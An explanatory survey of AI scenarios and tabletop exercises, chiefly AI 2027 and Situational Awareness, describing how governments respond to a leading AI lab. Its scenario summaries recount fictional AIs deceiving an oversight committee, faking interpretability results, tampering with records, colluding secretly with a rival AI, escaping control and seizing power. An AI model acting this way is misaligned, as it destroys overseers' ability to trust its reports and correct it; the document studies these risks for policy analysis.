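# How AI scenarios and wargames depict governments responding to a leading AI lab

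## What are AI scenarios and tabletop exercises, and who makes them?

People use AI scenarios and tabletop exercises to work out how governments and companies might act if artificial intelligence (AI) becomes far more powerful. A scenario is a written account of one possible future, told as a sequence of events. A tabletop exercise is a structured discussion in which people play officials, companies or states and decide what to do as a crisis unfolds. Forecasters, academics and think tanks have been producing both since about 2019. Much of their work is about a private company that may be about to build something a state regards as a matter of national survival.

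Unlike the first atomic bombs, which came out of a government project, advanced AI is coming out of companies, which hire the researchers and decide what to release and when. Several of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that usually means AI able to do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. A further stage, superintelligence, is AI much smarter than humans. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that no American government would let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence on its own, an idea he called "an insane proposition".

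Such a story centres on the leading lab, the company with the most advanced AI models. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, this lab is a fictional American firm named OpenBrain, and its competitors are three to nine months behind.

A thief would want the leading lab's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. In AI 2027, the weights fill a file of several terabytes on a guarded server, so stealing them takes a planned operation. The lab's research methods are easier to steal, because an employee can pass many of them on in conversation.

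Governments care about a lead of a few months because it might become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could decide a war. In AI 2027, worried defence officials ask whether a six-month lead in AI would let one side's hackers leave the other defenceless.

### How a turn is played

An invented example shows how the different forms work. Four people sit at a table, three of them playing the president of a country, the chief executive of its leading lab, and the leader of a rival state. The fourth is the facilitator, who runs the exercise and decides what each move achieves. The facilitator reads out the opening position. It is March, and the lab has told the president that its newest model now does most of the lab's research.

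In the first move, the president and the chief executive step into the corridor and agree that officials may inspect the model and the army will guard the data centre in return. They announce the deal to the other players. Meanwhile, the rival leader hands the facilitator a folded note ordering an agent inside the lab to copy the weights. The facilitator puts the chance of success at four in ten, rolls a ten-sided die and gets a three, so the theft succeeds. Of the players, only the rival leader learns of it.

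The second move opens in June with news that the lab's engineers have found traces of a large transfer out of the data centre, and nobody knows where it went. The president now wants the lab's staff and computers moved to a military base. The chief executive refuses and goes to court. The rival leader, who has the model but too few chips to run many copies of it, offers talks on a treaty. The facilitator rules that the court will delay the president's order for two months. The game stops there, and the facilitator reads out the hidden note. The players then argue about whether a real president would have waited for a judge.

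Written as a story, these events would be a scenario, and the die roll would be the same for every reader. Played at the table, they are a tabletop exercise. They are also a wargame, which is an exercise with opposing sides in which one side's moves change the other's situation. If nobody played the rival leader, and the facilitator announced the theft and asked a group of presidential advisers what they recommend, it would still be a tabletop exercise but not a wargame.

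People in the field use these words loosely. The AI Futures Project calls its game a tabletop exercise, although the players work against one another. The research organisation RAND has used both "games" and "exercises" for the same sessions.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) traces military wargames back to Prussia in the late 18th century. Avin and colleagues' own early AI games ran for four to eight turns, each covering a year or two. In each turn, players negotiated, then took private actions, then public ones, and the facilitator then gave a "world update" describing what had changed. The facilitator decided what each action achieved, sometimes using a random number generator, so the results depended a good deal on how that one person thought the world worked. Players could dispute the rulings in a debrief at the end.

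The facilitator has a narrower job in RAND's exercises, where the designers write both turns beforehand. The facilitator draws out discussion, while a notetaker records which questions the group got stuck on and what it wished it had ready.

Avin and colleagues, drawing on the policy scholar Edward Parson, argue that role-play suits problems where the outcome depends on how several parties react to one another, where nobody has a good list of the available choices, and where large organisations may have to work together. An expert writing a memo alone finds it hard to think through how a president, a chief executive and a foreign intelligence service would each respond to the others.

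### The works and their makers

Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript, on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter 2024). He wrote it for general readers and had no government client. Its main claim about governments is that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner calls this claim "not normative, but descriptive", though he also argues at length that such a project is the only sane option. The manuscript is closer to an essay than to a story, but it counts as a scenario because it contains a sequence of dated events.

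*AI 2027* is a story told month by month, with two alternative endings. Four forecasters wrote the content: Daniel Kokotajlo (another former OpenAI researcher), Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it for style. Their nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published it for the public and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". The four wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. The year in the title was the one they thought most likely for AGI when they published, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

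The same group runs the exercise for outsiders. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project reports that it has run the exercise more than 30 times, and that players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. A run takes four hours and works for eight to 14 people. It begins in April 2027 of the AI 2027 story, just after China has stolen the leading lab's model weights, because the makers regard that as the last point they can forecast with any confidence. Earlier games shaped the story itself.

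In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes taking part in one run of the exercise. About a dozen people sat round a conference table. One played the US president, another played the president's chief of staff, and one man represented the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll at the start determined its values. Each half-hour round covered a few months. The exercise is meant to explore outcomes that the two written endings leave out, and to let the players learn from them.

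*Intelligence Rising* grew out of the games that Avin and colleagues described. Academics at the University of Cambridge, Wichita State University and elsewhere have been developing it since 2019. In a typical session, four teams play governments and technology companies for four or five hours, using cards and dice, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*. Doctoral students in AI and staff at leading labs have played it, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that he would like to bring it to officials in Washington.

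The game is meant to teach and to explore. In the early games, Avin and colleagues asked players to choose, for roughly one action in ten, something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening. In 2025, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues published in the journal *Futures* the lessons that facilitators had drawn from the game.

RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises let participants rehearse their response to a crisis. Rich Girven, a member of the team, describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Each session lasts two hours and requires no advance preparation from participants, so the same crisis can be run many times with busy people. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 participants, some of whom have held such posts, play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials that advises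 the US president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present, and the group has to recommend a course of action to the president.

Girven reports that the team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios by October 2025. RAND now says on its page *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of simulations. RAND pays for the research with operating income and philanthropic gifts, including some from well-known funders of AI safety work such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. It states that donors have no influence on its findings.

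Governments and AI labs have also started to organise exercises. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by the think tank CIGI, describes a full-day exercise that CIGI co-hosted with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. In sessions described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, the UK's AI Security Institute worked with RAND Europe and the Canadian institute Mila, and senior officials played Cabinet members. In October 2026, Wilkins reported in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that top AI companies were running war games about a political revolt against their products.

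A scenario can also be a proposal. The AI Futures Project calls its 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, a recommendation rather than a prediction, unlike *AI 2027*, which is a forecast.

### Four government responses

Across these works, governments respond to a leading lab in four main ways.

An **oversight committee** supervises the lab while leaving it privately owned. In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee is a joint body of company leaders and government officials that governs OpenBrain. The most important features of any such committee are who sits on it and whether it can overrule the chief executive.

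**Seizure** means a government takes control of a company or its assets without the company's consent. It overlaps with nationalisation, in which the government takes ownership, by force or by purchase. Seizure can also happen without a change of ownership, for instance if officials take over a data centre but not the company's shares. The American law mentioned most often is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

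**Espionage** is mainly a response by states without a leading lab of their own. Spies usually target model weights, but sometimes research methods. The theft also influences how the lab's own government responds. Aschenbrenner expects the discovery of Chinese spying inside American labs to be a major reason Washington finally acts.

In a **negotiated partnership**, the company and the government agree to share the costs, control or results of a project. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A partnership differs from a seizure because the company consents, though its consent can be little more than nominal. Aschenbrenner himself puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks when he writes that the labs will merge into the national effort.

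The table shows where each response appears. "Open" means the designers have not written the response in, but players may choose or propose it.

| Work | Oversight committee | Seizure | Espionage | Negotiated partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | No joint committee; a government chain of command | Possible, not expected | China steals from the labs | Expected, through defence contracts or a joint venture |
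| AI 2027 | Yes | Considered and put off; a reserve plan to take rival firms' data centres | China steals the weights | Defence contract with security terms |
| Intelligence Rising | Open | Open; players of early versions broke up companies | Open; players of early versions tried it | Open; players of early versions tried it |
| AI Futures Project exercises | Open | Open | Has already happened when play begins | Open |
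| RAND Day After AGI | Open | Open | Open | A company asks for government support in one scenario |

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on Two Moonshots, the RAND scenario in the last row. In the scenario, an American company announces that it has reached AGI and asks Washington for direct support.

Some government behavior in these works falls outside the four columns. The AI Futures Project reports that in some runs of its exercise, governments are "asleep at the wheel" and power passes to the leading company by default. Axios reports that in Intelligence Rising, governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI.

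## What does the American government do in AI 2027?

In AI 2027, the American government signs a defence contract with OpenBrain, the fictional leading lab, in late 2026. It keeps adding terms over the following year, usually after a shock, but never takes ownership of the company. By October 2027 the additions include the Oversight Committee, whose ten votes decide how the story ends.

### A contract that keeps growing

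In AI 2027, the Department of Defense signs the first contract because it wants OpenBrain's models for cyber operations, data analysis and research, not in response to a particular crisis. The contract is an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most of the usual federal purchasing rules, and it carries a DX rating, the highest priority the Pentagon can give an order. OpenBrain gains a powerful customer and a place near the front of its suppliers' queues, although military bureaucracy slows the work down. The forecasters say in a note that they are "not at all confident" a real deal would take this form, and that they picked one to be concrete. The AI Futures Project has since reworded the online version so that the department scales up its contracting instead of beginning it.

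By January 2027 OpenBrain has a stronger model, Agent-2, which triples the speed of the company's research into better algorithms. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. OpenBrain gives this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, though it mainly wants to use Agent-2 for its own research. About 200 employees, 50 US officials and several Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. The officials include 15 from the White House, ten each from the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the federal cybersecurity agency, and five from the US AI Safety Institute, but nobody from Congress.

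In February OpenBrain's leaders voluntarily brief the National Security Council and other agencies on Agent-2. They believe that only the executive branch could still stop them, and that it would be displeased to learn of the model some other way. According to a note, they discount Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. They also hope the White House will cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps hold back competitors.

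In AI 2027, government officials care most about hacking. OpenBrain's model Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but the company can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but other cabinet officials call the idea premature. A staffer writes the president a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation. The tech industry leaders advising him warn that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He takes their advice, leaving OpenBrain private and only adding security requirements to the government's contract with it.

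The security measures come too late to stop Chinese intelligence from copying Agent-2's weights, which takes under two hours with the help of an insider's login. One of OpenBrain's AI agents detects the unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. Officials then place military and intelligence staff inside OpenBrain's security team, giving the company help it needs to hold off a foreign state. The president also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the fictional Chinese company in second place. They do little damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power to a single well-defended site. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

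### Clearances, wiretaps and contingency plans

In May the president and his advisers see an early version of Agent-3, which writes code better than any human. They agree that AGI is near but disagree about its consequences. They think the weights are now safe but worry that OpenBrain's research methods could leak, because its employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. The contract now requires everyone working on the models to have a security clearance within two months. The government speeds up the process, so OpenBrain keeps most of its staff. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and employees who sympathise with the AI safety movement lose their posts, the last group for fear that they might become whistleblowers. This removes some of the people most likely to warn the government about the models, while one spy remains undetected.

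The president's support helps OpenBrain most clearly in July, when competing American companies lobby for immediate rules to slow it down and fail. OpenBrain then releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, and no agency blocks the release, although outside testers have already found that a retrained version gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions for making a biological weapon. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation.

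By August, OpenBrain's AIs have made its research 25 times faster, and the mood among informed officials is as grim as during the worst of the Cold War. The president asks whether the AIs are really on America's side. OpenBrain assures him that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient. Officials know that the public dislikes AI, but they expect a catastrophic defeat by China if they stop. They offer job training and unemployment insurance but focus mainly on the race. They tighten export controls on chips, order OpenBrain to cut more of its internet connections, and wiretap its employees, which catches the last spy.

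American officials also make contingency plans. If America's lead over China shrinks, the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the data centres of competing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, against 10% for DeepCent. The Pentagon prepares a plan to bomb Chinese data centres as a last resort. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI escapes human control, and it agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty. China wants one, but its overtures fail because American officials would rather widen their lead.

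### The leak and the Oversight Committee

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The safety team wants to stop using it until they understand the problem. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. The story mentions no government official in these discussions.

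A whistleblower then leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Members of Congress issue subpoenas, and one in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AGI and hold summits to demand a pause. White House officials also fear that Agent-4 is misaligned, and they worry about jobs and how much power a private company now has.

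The government expands its existing contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, which includes several government employees. Congress passes no law, and OpenBrain's ownership does not change. Officials consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust, but back off after intense protests by employees. The success of the protests fits badly with the rest of the plot. Most of OpenBrain's human staff have had nothing useful to contribute since June, so a walkout should do the government little harm.

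OpenBrain so keeps its chief executive and stays private. The White House can tell the public that the company was out of control and that the government has now established oversight.

The committee's first big decision is whether to keep using Agent-4. The worried researchers argue that the whole project depends on a model that may be working against them. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive, and that slowing down would lose the lead unless the government sabotages China's project or negotiates a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed with more safety training and monitoring. Ten members vote, but the AI Futures Project does not specify how many of them are officials, or whether the officials could overrule the company if they voted together.

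### The race ending

In the ending the forecasters wrote first, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

The committee still meets, but it no longer works as a check, because its evidence now comes from the model it is supposed to oversee. Agent-5 has access to the company's internal messages, can predict what would alarm the members, and hides it from them. It builds a tool for inspecting its own thoughts, which passes every test and then falsely reports that the thoughts are harmless. The members, "jubilant" at the chance to beat China, give Agent-5 more freedom.

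In November China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. He fears that the United States could soon overthrow his government, and his experts have frightened him about misaligned AI. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

From December, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly. Legislators get access to the leading model only after it has begun to manipulate its users. During 2028, Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AIs make the same case about America in Beijing. Both countries build robot factories and arm themselves.

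The American and Chinese governments reach a deal in 2029 to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. The AIs proposed the idea, and Consensus-1 really serves the AIs. Politicians stay in office but control nothing that matters. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The plan to take over competitors' data centres plays no part in this ending.

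### The slowdown ending

In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down because its members are afraid and under immense public pressure. Two members switching their votes would produce the other ending's result. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question isolated copies of the model, catch them telling contradictory lies, and gather enough evidence to shut it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent because of the slowdown.

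The president makes up for this with computing power. In November 2027 he negotiates with the heads of the other American AI companies, who distrust OpenBrain's safety record and want to keep their influence. They agree to support "a form of soft nationalization" of their companies in return for concessions, including a place in the project. He then uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five closest American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain ends up with half the world's AI computing power, five times as much as DeepCent.

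This is formally a seizure, but it is closer to a negotiated partnership because the companies' leaders have agreed to the terms beforehand. They do not sue, they accept token payments, and they and many of their staff join OpenBrain. The story leaves out the companies' shareholders, who would bear the loss.

After the merger the Oversight Committee has five to ten tech executives and five to ten officials, including the president. A few of the people now in charge are fantasising about taking over the world, and the committee's new rules are partly a defence against its own members:

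- The full committee has to approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out the AIs' goals and rules.
- An order that the committee has formally approved outranks an order from any single leader.
- Every member can read the logs of all conversations with the models, apart from those of ordinary consumers, so nobody can secretly ask a superintelligence for help against the others.

Relations with China follow much the same course as before. In December diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. Neither government trusts the other to comply, so they do nothing. In February 2028 OpenBrain's latest model gives the president three options: hold back, race, or compromise. After consulting his advisers and the committee, he chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose".

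In AI 2027, AIs negotiate the deal between the United States and China. In July 2028, DeepCent's model secretly tells OpenBrain's model, Safer-4, that it is misaligned and willing to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources of outer space. To hide this bargain, the two AIs write a generous peace treaty that commits both countries to switching to chips that can run only treaty-abiding AI. Safer-4 reports the real bargain to the White House, while DeepCent's model tells Beijing only about the treaty. Around 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years. Countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

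The committee gives both major parties equal access to its AI for the 2028 election, partly on principle and partly because any member could reveal favoritism. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AIs. The vice president answers that Congress would be much too slow, and he wins the election easily.

At this point, the 10 to 20 people on the committee hold the real power. In an appendix, the AI Futures Project argues that this cannot last because the public would eventually notice and demand the power back. The committee would then have to give it up or use its AI to end democracy.

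The forecasters find both outcomes plausible. A member who believes in democracy could alert Congress or the press. If the committee then split, the AIs would not all work for one side, and Congress could act. But ambitious members might purge the objectors first, and others might fear that a more open government would uncover their past crimes. By 2030 the members probably know which outcome has occurred, even if nobody else does.

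### How the forecasters qualify the story

The forecasters wrote the race ending by repeatedly asking what would most plausibly happen next. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same point but asked what would most likely leave humans in control, and they found this ending harder to write. They describe it as muddling through with the help of luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles", and they think it makes optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers could align a superintelligence.

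The AI Futures Project thinks the committee is right to slow down, but it rejects many of the other choices in both branches and recommends neither ending. It promised to set out its own policy proposals separately.

The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but it was not their median estimate. In the story, an AI that outperforms the best human coders arrives in March 2027, while Eli Lifland's median forecast for it was 2030. In July 2025 the group moved its median another year and a half later.

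The speed of events matters even more to the political story than the starting date. During 2027 the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything, but the forecasters think this could plausibly take up to five times as long. Five years would include at least one presidential election and two congressional elections. Legislators and judges who are too slow to affect events in AI 2027 might then have time to act.

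### The political assumptions and their critics

In AI 2027, the president and his staff are the best-informed people in government, but most of what they know comes from OpenBrain. OpenBrain's leaders tell officials early about what the models can do because they want to impress them. When the president asks if the models are safe, the same leaders reassure him, and the government tightens its control only after a leak to a newspaper. If the White House had its own inspectors inside the lab, it might have learned of the problem with Agent-4 in September. The 50 informed officials include five from the AI Safety Institute, but those five play no part in discovering the problem.

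Foreign allies know much less. OpenBrain has promised to show Britain's AI Security Institute its models before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so the British government does not hear about models the company keeps for itself. America's closest intelligence partners get limited access to Agent-3 in August, but only because the American government wants their goodwill in case of a conflict. When the allies learn about Agent-4, they protest and hold summits, but their actions do not affect either ending.

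Congress has little more influence. It sends subpoenas in October, and in the slowdown ending it approves some payments for workers who have lost their jobs. It takes no part in the decision to merge the country's AI companies. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique posted on the forum GreaterWrong, questions whether a merger could go so smoothly. It argues that companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta would remain important, and that their political influence would complicate any nationalisation.

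In a note, the AI Futures Project accepts that taking data centres from unwilling chief executives would be "a huge political and legal nightmare", and suggests that the government might offer them something in return for their agreement. In the slowdown ending, the government does this with five companies in less than a month. That is possible if all five leaders believe that superintelligence is months away and that a seat on the committee is worth more than their companies, but the plan could fail if even one of them refused and had good lawyers.

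The president also relies heavily on the industry. He turns down nationalisation on the advice of tech leaders, and in the race ending he rejects China's treaty on the word of OpenBrain's executives. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the blogger SE Gyges reads the whole plot as a variation on an OpenAI business plan, because the government liquidates the leading lab's competitors and gives it their staff and hardware. Gyges also complains that the scenario buries its most alarming element, a company on its way to world domination. The plot does favour OpenBrain as Gyges says, but *AI 2027* treats the resulting concentration of power as a danger and devotes two appendices to it.

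Fear of China settles almost every close decision. It is the reason for racing on in August and the main argument for keeping Agent-4 in October. OpenBrain's leaders think a two-month lead over DeepCent is too small to let them stop, but when the lead grows to three months, they see no reason to stop because they are winning. Even in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes ahead with models that its researchers can no longer follow, because DeepCent is close behind.

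*Review: AI 2027*, published by Inference Magazine, calls this part of the story "extremely unrealistic". The reviewer argues that great powers want a stable balance and fear anything that might upset nuclear deterrence. Even appearing to have a decisive lead would be dangerous because it could provoke the other side to attack, so nobody on the committee would be jubilant. It would be in both governments' interest to check each other's capabilities and to let their own be checked.

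The reviewer also doubts that a lead of a few months would grow into a decisive one. In the forecasters' model, superhuman coders make AI research five times faster. The reviewer expects a gain between 20% and threefold, because labs lack the computing power to run more experiments even if they write code faster. If the reviewer is right, a two-month pause would set the United States back about two months, and the main argument against stopping Agent-4 would be much weaker.

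An interview with Vice President JD Vance gives the forecasters some support. After AI 2027 came out, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance, who had read it, whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. Gyges quotes the exchange as proof that the scenario backfired, arguing that readers take away a story about beating China, partly because Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings and only American AI ever turns out safe. A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought Gyges was being unfair to Vance, and saw it as a success that he had not dismissed a pause outright. Vance's reason for hesitating is the same one the committee hears in the story, but he gave it in an interview, and officials in a real crisis might weigh the risk of war more heavily.

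Gyges adds that the public takes AI 2027 as a recommendation, whatever its makers intended. The AI Futures Project had already denied in its notes that it was trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, writing, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". Officials may still read the scenario as a recommendation.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, challenges the idea that anyone could end up with total control. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he points out that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, yet by 2029 the same world can expect cures for cancer and ageing. Buterin concedes that many of the defences he proposes look unrealistic on a short timeline today, but argues that a world advancing that fast could build them. His objection applies to both endings, where the committee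 and Consensus-1 each rule because nobody else can resist them. Even after the merger in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has half of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent about a tenth, which leaves about 40% with others.

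## What do other written scenarios have governments do?

In AI 2027, the American government supervises one private company through a contract. Other scenarios give the government a much larger or smaller role. Some also include several equally advanced labs, so officials must choose between companies as well as decide how much pressure to put on them.

### A government project by 2028

Situational Awareness gives the state the largest role. Aschenbrenner predicts a government effort, which he calls The Project, and gives five main reasons for thinking a private company could not do the job.

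He thinks superintelligence will probably have made the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so the armed forces will have to replace it. They will also quickly need new defences, for instance against superhuman hackers and against drone swarms that could destroy the country's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. AGI would then be a defence project even if companies nominally ran it.

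A defence project has to protect its secrets, and Aschenbrenner doubts that any company can do so against a Chinese state that has made stealing them its top priority. Researchers would have to accept strict vetting, constant monitoring and limits on leaving, and someone would have to guard the data centres against physical attack. He considers security almost a sufficient reason by itself, because a thief who copied the model would wipe out America's lead and could ignore all its makers' precautions.

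He also objects to leaving such a weapon under a chief executive's command. Once AIs do most of a lab's work, its chief executive could attempt a coup without the employees' help. The American military could already seize power, but laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained it. AI companies' special governance structures, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023. The company reinstated him within days.

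Safety is Aschenbrenner's fourth reason. A lab that wants to slow down and make its models safer needs its competitors to slow down too. Regulators could arrange that if AI developed gradually, but he expects a year in which the situation changes every week. He imagines a lab whose safety tests give ambiguous results. It could delay its next model by three months, but intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current one and is racing ahead. He compares such decisions to fighting a war.

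His last reason is diplomatic. He wants close allies to pool their resources under something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill combined their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Other countries, including dictatorships, would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own attempts to build it.

These are reasons for a government to want control, but they do not show that it would act in time. Aschenbrenner relies on two analogies to argue that it would. In late February 2020 few American officials took Covid seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began more slowly. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but the resulting committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, and the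 full effort did not start until December 1941. The government eventually mobilised in both cases. Aschenbrenner gives no examples of dangers that officials saw coming and neglected, so we cannot infer from his analogies how often mobilisation happens.

In Aschenbrenner's timetable, the mood in Washington turns sombre in 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI has helped a novice make a biological weapon or has hacked a critical system by itself. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading labs merge, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. Superintelligence follows by 2030. The most likely legal form is a joint venture between the labs, the big cloud computing companies and the government. Aschenbrenner notes that The Project would be "unprecedentedly privatized" by the standard of nuclear weapons, since companies that make parts for them are not allowed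 to possess an assembled one. Once the danger had passed, companies could sell civilian versions, much as Boeing used what it had learned from bombers to build airliners.

Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm The Project's key officials. He wants to avoid repeating the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which Congress and even the vice president did not know about. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out how to organise The Project, and he does not say what would happen if a lab refused to join.

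*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". It also warns that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all of America's leading labs. If so, merging the labs would bring Chinese spies into the combined project along with the researchers.

Early critics focused on the technical forecasts. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that AGI by 2027 depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Those forecasts have since held up better than the political ones. The scorecard *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) found that, by May 2026, most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts it examined had come true or were on track. But the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and Washington had loosened its export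 controls. Aschenbrenner's deadline runs to 2028, so his political forecasts could still come true.

### Officials inside three rival companies

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reworks AI 2027 so that two other American labs, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain. It also assumes that officials react somewhat more competently and that AIs are slightly easier to align.

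China still steals OpenBrain's model early in 2027, and the White House responds by putting military and intelligence staff into the security teams of all three labs. The next event is a warning shot, a harmful or alarming AI incident that falls short of catastrophe but could prompt governments to act. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medicines. The model removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. Its logs show that it had identified the risk but did not report it.

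Congress, which does very little in AI 2027, now passes a long-debated law requiring AI companies to give the Department of Energy the weights of their most advanced models for national security tests. Congress also authorises $1.5 billion for research into understanding and controlling AI, and the White House posts more officials at each company.

In October, as in AI 2027, a whistleblower leaks evidence that OpenBrain's Agent-4 is misaligned. The president has Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, examine each other under the Department of Energy's supervision. After a week the results are ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records. Government experts still think Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy.

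In the AI Futures Project's original story, a committee has to decide the same question with little evidence beyond what OpenBrain's own staff provide. In this scenario, officials have the weights, a second opinion from another lab's model, and the authority to act on it. They can get that second opinion only because the other lab's model is comparable and happens to be honest. If one company were far ahead, the government would have no comparable model to test that company's model against.

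The shutdown also comes too late, because Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers copy it, and the copy escapes from China to computers around the world. In November American intelligence learns that DeepCent has overtaken the American labs. The president uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which has absorbed NeuroMorph. This reverses the forced sale in AI 2027, where the leading lab gets its competitors' computers. A new Oversight Committee takes over all decisions important to national security.

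Agent-4 then publishes its own weights and offers to help dozens of governments resist American domination. The United States threatens trade restrictions against any country that accepts this help. It also sets aside 15% of American AI computing power for governments that let American inspectors into their large data centres. The closest allies, including Britain, Japan, France and Germany, get seats on the Oversight Committee, but can vote only on certain high-stakes decisions, such as those that might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. More than a dozen countries, including India and Brazil, refuse the American offer.

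In December, Iran attacks an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The American and Chinese AIs and Agent-4 negotiate a settlement among themselves, and governments sign a treaty that at first shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Humanity survives, but the two misaligned AIs get three quarters of outer space.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped choose the plot's turns, finds the upheaval and the treaty a bit too fast and optimistic, though he says similar things often happen in the group's exercises. One reader objected that the public and the government were far too competent. They cited polls in which AI ranked as the least important issue, and guessed that an AI would have to kill about 10,000 people to cause such a shift. The AI Futures Project explains why four deaths provoke such a strong reaction. Labs in a close race need revenue, so they release powerful products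 early, and voters are already angry about lost jobs by the time the patients die.

### Secret projects, licences and bargains

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The team developed them by consulting experts and systematically searching through possible combinations of events. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI automates its own research and whether one actor or many control AI. Each has two endings, and the US government does not take ownership of a lab in any of the ten.

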